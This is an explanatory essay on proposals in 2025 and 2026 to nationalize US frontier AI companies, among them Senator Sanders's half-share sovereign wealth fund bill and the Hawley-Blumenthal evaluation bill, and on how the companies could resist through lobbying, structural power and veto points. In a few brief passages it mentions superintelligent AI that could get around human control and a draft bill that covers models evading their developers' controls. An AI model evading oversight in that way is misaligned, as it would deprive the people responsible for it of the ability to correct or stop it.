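# How AI companies could use politics to resist nationalization

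## What nationalizing AI companies would mean and who has proposed it

Nationalization is the transfer of ownership or control of a private company to the state, by purchase or compulsion. Since 2025 American politicians of both parties have raised it as an option for the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has written a bill to take half of these companies' stock. A Republican and a Democratic senator have jointly put the word "nationalization" into a bill on AI testing. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes. In June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis contractor Palantir, warned his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", as Fortune (2026) reported.

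The companies and their allies can act before such a law passes instead of waiting to fight it in court. They can lobby, spend money on elections, argue that public ownership would give China the lead in AI, enlist their investors, or offer the government a small stake to try to avoid a large one. Organised political action of this kind by a threatened industry is called counter-mobilization. How much of it a proposal provokes probably depends on what the proposal would take away. The word "nationalization" doesn't make that clear, because people use it both for turning a company into a government agency and for the government owning 5 percent of one.

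### Forms of nationalization

Full ownership is the strongest form of nationalization. The state holds every share in the company or absorbs it into a government agency, then appoints the managers and bears the losses. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose this for both companies if they fail commercially.

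Senator Sanders has proposed that the government take a compulsory half share in AI companies. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a majority, and could pass one if a single private shareholder sided with it. In a company with many scattered shareholders, a half share is therefore close to full control.

When the state takes a minority stake in a company, it becomes one investor among several. The Trump administration has acquired a number of these stakes. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* describes how the government converted $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion of other funding into a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and took 5 percent of the mining company Lithium Americas in return for deferring $182 million of debt payments.

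A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, usually with little or no claim on profit. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel as part of the agreement that let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

Under compelled production, the state orders a company to supply it without owning any of the company. The main instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to prioritize orders deemed necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

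This ranking is based on how much of the company the state owns, which does not always match how much practical force a measure has. A sweeping production order could change a company far more than a passive 10 percent holding would. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act also gives the president authority over the distribution of scarce materials and services. A president who directed all the necessary computing power to a government project would in effect ban large training runs anywhere else, without taking any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The act is also a poor basis for the middle forms because it does not mention equity, as Senator Jack Reed noted at a Senate hearing that Lawfare describes.

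The term "soft nationalization" often describes government control of a company's decisions through contracts, orders, licences or small stakes, without ownership of the company. An essay in Tech Policy Press counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases simply as nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun for AI. Law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Ashley Deeks are more cautious. In *National Security and the New Command Economy* (2026), they find "overtones of a command economy" in the Intel and U.S. Steel deals, but also see the deals as building on older practice. Opponents of nationalization have their own reasons to define it broadly. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats central management and state ownership as two versions of one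 recurring demand.

If export controls count as nationalization, as they do under the broad definition, then the companies have already failed to prevent it, and there is nothing left to explain about how they might. The narrower definition also separates a subsidy that comes with a small government stake from the loss of half a company's stock, and companies respond very differently to the two.

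### Regulation and the hard cases

Regulation restricts what an owner may do, but the owner still makes every decision the rules leave open and keeps the profit. Nationalization transfers those decisions, the profit, or both to the state. This difference is a workable test for whether a doubtful case counts as nationalization.

OpenAI has reportedly discussed donating a 5 percent stake to the government. This would not be nationalization, because the public would gain that share of any profit but almost no control over the company's decisions. It could still become soft nationalization if officials came to expect a say in those decisions, or if the company gave the shares because it feared something worse.

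A government seat on the board is a similar case. One director out of nine can see the board's papers and argue, but the others can outvote them. If that director could veto the sale of the company or the release of a model, the seat would effectively be a golden share. Giving the government half the seats would transfer real control, even if the state owned no stock.

An order to withdraw a model is harder to classify, because it can fall on either side of the line between regulation and nationalization. If a statute bars the release of any model that fails a published test, and a regulator pulls one that failed, that is regulation, however much revenue the developer loses. But if officials order the withdrawal under a general power, with no standard that the developer could have met beforehand, and decide case by case when the model may return, they are making product decisions. A few such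 orders in a row would amount to soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly treats the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a dispute over who defines the boundary between safe use and strategically necessary use.

### Consolidation

Consolidation means merging several AI companies' frontier work into one supervised entity. It is separate from public ownership. The state could own half of every company and keep them all competing, or a single private consortium could do all frontier work under a government inspector.

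Some AI safety researchers want consolidation, or at least plan for it, because competition discourages caution. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to shorten its tests. A single project would weaken that reason, at least inside the country, and give supervisors only one project to watch. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralization is desirable, describes the supervision a single government-led project would permit: a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop the training of new models, formal checkpoints at which the project must make an affirmative case for safety, and emergency channels through which technical staff could halt work. Security is another reason. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing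 a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says a single project could come about through nationalization of existing developers, a separate government project or a public-private partnership, and leaves open which is most likely.

Safety researchers disagree about whether nationalization would help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates a national project as probably the most secure option, but warns that it would concentrate power in a way that could undermine democracy and alarm other states. It considers a US-led project with allies as an alternative. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively opposes centralizing the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work) because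 of the risks from concentrated power. It also argues that a single Western project might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, and that a project founded to beat China would be politically harder to pause. A company opposing consolidation could therefore quote safety researchers.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) mentions nationalization once. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The last of the programme's eight tasks is to develop "proposed options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures" to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence. This task applies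 only if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get around human control.

The clause would only produce a document. It does not authorise or fund a seizure or purchase, or require officials to recommend nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law before any shareholder lost shares. The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days and to update it every year. The list of what the plan must contain includes licensing, certification and monitoring of computing hardware, but does not mention nationalization again.

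The binding parts of S. 2938 are strict regulation. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A company lobbying against the bill might well care more about these duties than about the nationalization clause, so its opposition would be weak evidence that it opposes nationalization itself.

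### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Sanders's bill goes much further. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund run by a government, starting with shares that the companies hand over as a tax. Such funds usually invest surplus state revenue, as Patrick Schena explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). Sanders announced the bill in early June 2026 in a *New York Times* essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and released the text on June 18.

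**Who pays.** The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. "Computing infrastructure" includes the chips in AI data centers. The bill would apply to chip designers and data center operators as well as AI laboratories, which helps explain why Sanders's office estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion.

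Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 percent of all its equity. The company could not buy back old shares and hand those over instead, and it would have to issue the new shares even if its charter limited the number of shares. The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion. Many technology founders keep control through a small class of stock with extra votes, but the Treasury would get as many of those shares as the founders have, so the founders could not use them to outvote it.

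Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the company owes it again on any equity it issues afterwards, including stock employees receive when their options vest. Otherwise the public's half of the company would shrink with every funding round.

An imaginary company with 100 shares and a value of $100 billion shows the effect. The American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, also starts its illustration from 100 shares. To give the Treasury half of the company, it would have to issue 100 new shares. Issuing 50 would give the Treasury only a third, 50 out of 150.

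| Holder | Before the tax | After the tax | After a new investor buys 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20 shares (20%) | 20 shares (10%) | 20 shares (8%) |
| Employees | 15 shares (15%) | 15 shares (7.5%) | 15 shares (6%) |
| Earlier investors | 65 shares (65%) | 65 shares (32.5%) | 65 shares (26%) |
| New investor | none | none | 25 shares (10%) |
| Treasury | none | 100 shares (50%) | 125 shares (50%) |
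| Total | 100 shares | 200 shares | 250 shares |

Existing owners keep all their shares, but each owner's percentage of the company halves. Because the Treasury pays nothing for its stock, if the market still values the company at $100 billion, the value of each share falls from $1 billion to $500 million, and the founders' holding falls from $20 billion to $10 billion.

The last column matters to companies that still need to raise a great deal of money, because under the law raising capital would dilute private owners about twice as fast as it does now. The Treasury's half stays fixed, so the new investor's tenth has to come entirely out of the private half. The founders' stake falls from 10 percent to 8, a loss of one fifth. Without the law, selling a tenth of the company would shrink their stake by only a tenth.

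**Who votes the shares.** A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). Five seats are for people with particular backgrounds: labor, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists, although Sanders's summary of the bill refers to "bipartisan names". The protection for the minority is a rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, could hold no financial interest in the companies, and could not work for them for five years afterwards. The president could remove them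 only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission would place as many directors on each board as its shares entitle it to. Sanders promised "equal representation" in his essay, but the bill sets no number. These directors would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. Unlike the safety researchers' plans for a single project, the bill bars the commission from using its votes in two competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. This rule would hinder the government's directors if they wanted two laboratories to slow down together.

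**What the public receives.** Each year Congress could appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, for direct payments to Americans and for needs such as health care, education and housing. If the fund averaged $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion before running costs, or a little over $1,000 a person. That money is not assured, because payouts could not require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders said the cash would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not currently profitable. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would collect the same dividends on the other half of the shares.

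Sanders's office also states that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. This is true only in the sense that the government would have invested no money. The fund would bear half of any fall in value, and the yearly payment would shrink too. The bill does forbid using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

**Separation.** A company that does both AI and other business would have 90 days to split them. After that, the AI company could not run or finance any other business, share directors with one, or have a parent company that owns one. Google would have to give up either its AI work or its search engine, though it is unclear where one ends and the other begins. The tax would then fall on the AI company alone. Ninety days is very short for such a break-up, and the tax would be due at the deadline even if the company had not finished.

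Analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted that the bill would drive companies abroad. The bill covers the simplest case, in which a foreign company buys the American one. US tax law would still treat the buyer as American if the American company's former shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers still worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income remained there. The bill exempts a buyer with substantial business in its new home country. These rules would cover a company that only moved its legal home, but they would do much less about a founder who started the next company in another country.

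Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and the Constitution's limits on taking property are another obstacle. So far, the bill matters to the companies because it turned a slogan into 38 pages of legislative text that a later Congress could take up.

### The case for public ownership

Sanders first argues that the wealth from AI belongs in part to everyone whose books, journalism, code, art and conversation the companies used to train their models, mostly without permission or payment. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the models learned from humanity's collective experience. Writers at the LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, make the same claim more bluntly, saying that the models would be worthless without the public's data. The argument supports a public share but doesn't explain why that share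 should be half. It also applies better to companies that build language models than to robot factories or chip designers, which the bill would tax at the same rate.

His second reason is accountability. A few executives now make decisions about jobs and safety that affect everyone, and public directors could block them. Sanders also mentions the fear that AI smarter than people might escape control. He presents the industry as already partly persuaded, since OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Those proposals are about sharing money, and in the passages Sanders quotes, neither company accepts a compulsory half share or a public veto. He told reporters that he wants to go further than Altman does.

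Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but reject his method. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which appeared ten days before the bill's text, they warn that a government that owns AI stock will want its price to rise, and so will be tempted to remove regulation and suppress competition. They cite Norway's oil-funded wealth fund, whose holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and argue that the state's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. They would instead tax the energy use of data centers and have governments build public AI models to compete with private ones, as Swiss researchers have done with a model called Apertus. The bill partly addresses their concern by allowing public directors to put safety ahead of profit. But a yearly payment set at 5 percent of market value would create the pressure they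 describe by giving every American household an interest in the share price.

In August 2026 the same two writers went further, calling for the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic entirely if investors conclude that the companies can never earn a lasting profit. Research would go to public bodies modelled on the national laboratories, and the computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. This is more consistent with their June article than it looks, because a public agency has no share price to protect. But both companies had recently filed to go public amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, and the writers conceded that they could not say when the companies would fail.

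The socialist magazine Jacobin has published the broadest argument for nationalization. In *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, Dustin Guastella supports the half share, arguing that the public built AI. He adds that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, the government should nationalize it rather than bail it out as it did the banks in 2008. In *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), Ben Burgis supports going beyond half even without a crisis. He argues that if executives are right that their products will destroy a large part of all jobs, they can hardly call it unfair for the public to take a share of their companies.

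Others on the left are unconvinced by nationalization. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that state ownership would give elected officials, currently the Trump administration, control of AI, when the workers AI affects should control it. The article also cites Cecilia Rikap, who considers an American takeover unjust to the rest of the world, whose data trained the models too. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects nationalization altogether, arguing that AI exists to cheapen labor and that public ownership would not change that.

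Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published by the news site Zeteo on October 30, 2026, that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which, in his account, regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats that threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is a hostile reading of a rule about when the government may step in. That reading doesn't undermine his broader point that people who believe they may be building something so lethal are asking the public to trust them with it.

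A year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (November 2025), Ackerman had proposed that when the companies asked for a bailout, the government should use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts at near-confiscatory prices and take control of their infrastructure. He admitted that the act probably does not permit outright nationalization and that the idea had little political support at the time.

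The conditional proposals would meet a different kind of resistance than Senator Sanders's plan would. He wants to take stock from companies that are rich, growing and well able to fight back. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, like Ackerman in 2025, would wait until the companies were short of money and perhaps asking Congress for it. The companies would then have less to spend on elections, and their investors might prefer a government purchase at a low price to bankruptcy.

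## Lobbying and the advantage of those who only need to block

Most proposals to nationalize AI companies need Congress to pass a law. Companies that oppose the bill can stop it at any one of several stages, without persuading Congress as a whole.

### What counts as counter-mobilization

Counter-mobilization aims to stop a measure or make it too politically damaging to attempt. A threatened company can also respond without campaigning against the measure. It can move abroad, which puts some of its assets out of the law's reach. It can sue, once there is a law or order to challenge, and ask a judge to apply existing rules. Its owners can sell, so that someone else bears the loss. Any of these becomes counter-mobilization when the company uses it as a threat, as when a founder tells a Senate committee that he will incorporate in Singapore if the bill passes.

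Much of the AI industry's political work since 2025 has opposed state AI laws, which have nothing to do with who owns the companies. That work still leaves the companies with legislators who have sided with them before and lobbyists who know the committee staff, both of which would be useful against a nationalization bill. It is fairest to classify the work as opposition to state regulation that also builds capacity to resist nationalization. Classifying it as resistance to nationalization would make the category too broad, since money spent on power-line permits would then count too.

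Anthropic has given money to a group that favours AI regulation, and Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the company restricted its contribution to policy education. A modest law can protect a company from a harsher one, because legislators who have just passed it may feel they have dealt with the problem. The donation could therefore be a form of counter-mobilization, even though it looks like the reverse. Outsiders can't observe the company's motive, so it is more useful to look at what the law it asks for would let the government do.

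In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would cover dangers that meet the threshold Ackerman attacked, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained policies the company had advocated since June.

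Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could forestall stronger regulation later. If he is right, the draft would regulate the companies through a formal evaluation system, but it would also replace the government's loosely defined powers with a short list of conditions. That would make it harder for officials to take control of a company's decisions one order at a time, which would defend companies against soft nationalization whether or not Anthropic intended it.

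Even when companies openly lobby against a bill, its failure doesn't prove that the lobbying worked. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate that month, three AI measures had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). One was a safety bill from Senator Hawley. He and Senator Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

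Company pressure could explain these delays, but so could an approaching election, a president who preferred something else, or leaders who didn't want a vote that would split their party. Most bills in any Congress die without a vote, including many that no company opposed. Better evidence of company influence would be a bill that was advancing until the companies intervened, or a legislator who changed position after they did. Such evidence is rare because leaders usually leave no public record of why they didn't schedule a vote.

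### Instrumental and structural power

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political action such as lobbying and donations. Structural power comes from the government's dependence on a business for investment, jobs or technology, and a company can have it without lobbying.

Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, he argued, private owners decide how much to invest, what to build and how many people to hire, yet voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials can forbid a company to do something but can't order it to invest, so they have to offer inducements, and they learn to avoid policies that would alarm owners. This works without anyone making a threat, because each owner invests less when expected profit falls, and officials anticipate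 it.

Lindblom's mechanism would be at its strongest against a nationalization bill, because investors who expected to lose half of a company would have reason to stop funding it as soon as the bill looked likely to pass, long before the Treasury received any shares. But a government that takes over a company can do the investing itself, which it can't do when it only taxes or regulates. The companies' structural power against nationalization therefore depends partly on whether the state could afford to replace private capital.

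The government also depends on the companies' technology. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive listed a two-year, $200 million defence agreement and the use of the company's models on classified networks (Amodei 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). Officials who rely on those models have a reason not to disrupt their supplier, but they also have a reason to want control over it, so this dependence can also push a government towards nationalization.

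In practice, it is hard to separate the power of lobbying from the power companies have because officials fear losing investment. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy 2026) reports that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad state AI bills because they considered them too onerous for the industry's development. The governors may have feared losing investment, as Lindblom would expect, or lobbyists may have told them that they would lose it. Lobbying probably works best on officials who already partly believe such warnings.

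### Veto points

A veto point is a stage at which opponents can stop a measure, such as a committee, a chamber of Congress, the president or a court. The number of veto points can matter more than the opponents' strength. In *Health Politics* (1992), the political scientist Ellen Immergut compared attempts to introduce national health insurance in Switzerland, France and Sweden, where doctors resisted government control of their work. Swiss doctors did best, because opponents of a law could force a referendum on it. Swedish doctors did worst, because the cabinet could rely on its majority in parliament and opponents had nowhere else to stop the bill.

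Suppose a nationalization bill has to pass a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with a 50 percent chance at each stage. Its overall chance is about 6 percent. If the companies concentrate on the committee and lower the bill's chance there to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 2.5 percent. To undo that, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other three stages to about 68 percent, which would mean winning over hundreds of legislators and a president to make up for a few dozen committee members.

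The companies also gain by concentrating their effort on one stage. If they spread the same total reduction evenly, cutting the bill's chance at each stage by 7.5 percentage points, the bill would still have a 3.3 percent chance of passing.

The multiplication assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next, which is false in Congress because the same election, scandal or crisis affects every stage. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely political climates. In one, perhaps after an AI disaster or an expensive bailout, the bill has a 0.9 chance at each stage. In the other, it has a 0.1 chance. The average at any single stage is still 0.5, but the bill's overall chance is now about 33 percent, because the four successes tend to occur in the same climate. A company that relied on the first calculation would underestimate its danger about fivefold, and its error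 would be largest in the climate where lobbying is least likely to help.

A bill can also fail at one stage because of what is expected at a later one. A committee chair, for example, has little reason to spend weeks on a bill that the president has promised to veto. Supporters can avoid some stages by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. For taxes and spending, they can also use budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Senator Sanders wrote his half share as a tax, which might make it eligible. Senate rules would probably exclude the parts about board seats and voting, because reconciliation is meant for provisions whose main effect is on the budget.

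### How well money predicts who wins

The most thorough test of these ideas is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues. They drew a random sample of Washington lobbyists from disclosure records, giving more weight to the most active, and asked each one which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 policy issues, many of them obscure, from the last years of the Clinton presidency and the first years of George W. Bush's. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants on each issue by the outcome they wanted, and followed the issues for four years. Issues entered the sample whether or not Congress acted on them, so the method avoids the problem of bills that never get a vote.

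On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. The side that spent more on lobbying, or gave more to campaigns, won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies helped considerably more than outspending the other side.

This doesn't mean lobbying is useless. Companies spend most when they are most threatened, so heavy spending can accompany defeat without causing it. Rich and poor groups were also often on the same side. And existing policy already reflects past victories by well-funded groups, so they benefit when nothing changes. AI companies benefit in the same way on ownership, because current law leaves them in private hands. They would be defending the status quo, which usually wins. But a fight over half the stock of an industry would attract far more attention than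 the typical issue in the sample, and attention is what makes large changes possible.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to calculations in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the watchdog group POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026: *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

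Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Lobbyists told the newspaper that the AI industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington.

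| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million | POGO |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | digi.no |

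The published counts don't fully agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending at $3.17 million in the second quarter, with Anthropic alone ahead of Nvidia. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for all three, which would leave Nvidia with roughly $2.9 million, almost as much as the other two combined. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently, but the upward trend is clear either way.

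These sums are small next to what nationalization would cost shareholders. If the government took half of a company worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would lose $500 billion. Lowering the chance of that by one percentage point would be worth $5 billion to them. POGO finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying on all subjects since the start of 2024. Either they don't yet consider a takeover likely, or they doubt that more lobbying would make it much less likely.

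Lobbyists must disclose the subjects they work on, but not which side they take or how much they spend on each. For example, Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), filed when the firm took on Anthropic as a client that November, lists six lobbyists. All had worked in Congress or the executive branch, and one was a former special assistant to President Trump. The subjects listed are the administration's AI Action Plan, AI safety and governance, national security, export controls, energy and infrastructure. Public ownership is not among them, but "safety and governance" is broad enough to cover the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which the senators had introduced a month before the registration took effect.

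### The campaign to override state AI laws

The industry's largest lobbying effort has been for federal preemption, a national law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Stan reports that companies want one national framework and argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China.

In 2025 AI companies came close to winning a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House included it in a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. The industry was also divided. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard but opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative. Anthropic then supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols.

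*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt by Republicans in Congress that November, which failed. The administration then acted on its own, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main steps. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has that power.

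The pressure may have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker one based on notices to the public. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the replacement in May 2026, had expressed reservations about the original when he signed it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

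In Congress, by contrast, each draft offered the companies less. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a plan to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to three subjects: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In return for this narrower preemption, the companies would have had to accept an emergency power described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent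 catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The July bill was better for them in one respect, because its preemption would not expire after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to this and added that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for outside audits would take years to develop. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included consumer groups, AI safety organisations and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let states go beyond any federal standard.

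By November, Trahan had rewritten her bill along those lines. It now proposes nearly the opposite of what the industry had asked for. Under this "floor preemption", federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force.

After 17 months with a sympathetic president and his party in control of both chambers, the companies have no preemption statute. They needed to pass a bill, and the veto points worked against them. The same veto points would help them block a nationalization bill, so this defeat does not suggest they would lose that fight too. It does show that Republican legislators will abandon the industry when it asks for something unpopular. If a popular nationalization bill came to a vote, the companies could not assume that the party would protect them.

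### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and will have three proposals for regulating frontier AI to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

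| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and power to block release |

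None of the three would give the government any shares. The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to soft nationalization, because it would let a Commerce Department body require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A single published limit for all companies would be strict regulation, but if officials negotiated a separate limit with each laboratory and revised it as they saw fit, they would be managing its research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents the bill as ordinary safety law in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that "no industry gets to police itself".

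The election takes one veto point away from the companies' Republican allies. Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor, where the House bills of 2026 had stalled. Companies can still lobby those Democrats but can no longer count on leaders who share the president's dislike of regulation.

The Senate's 60-vote rule remains, so a party with fewer than 60 seats needs votes from the other party. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, is still talking to Trahan but has not sponsored the new version.

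The bills would next need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He might not veto all three, because the MONITOR Act would, as Hashim and colleagues observe, in effect codify his administration's current approach to model releases. Companies could also keep lobbying after passage. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which would give them time to press the Commerce Department for lenient rules or a later Congress for repeal.

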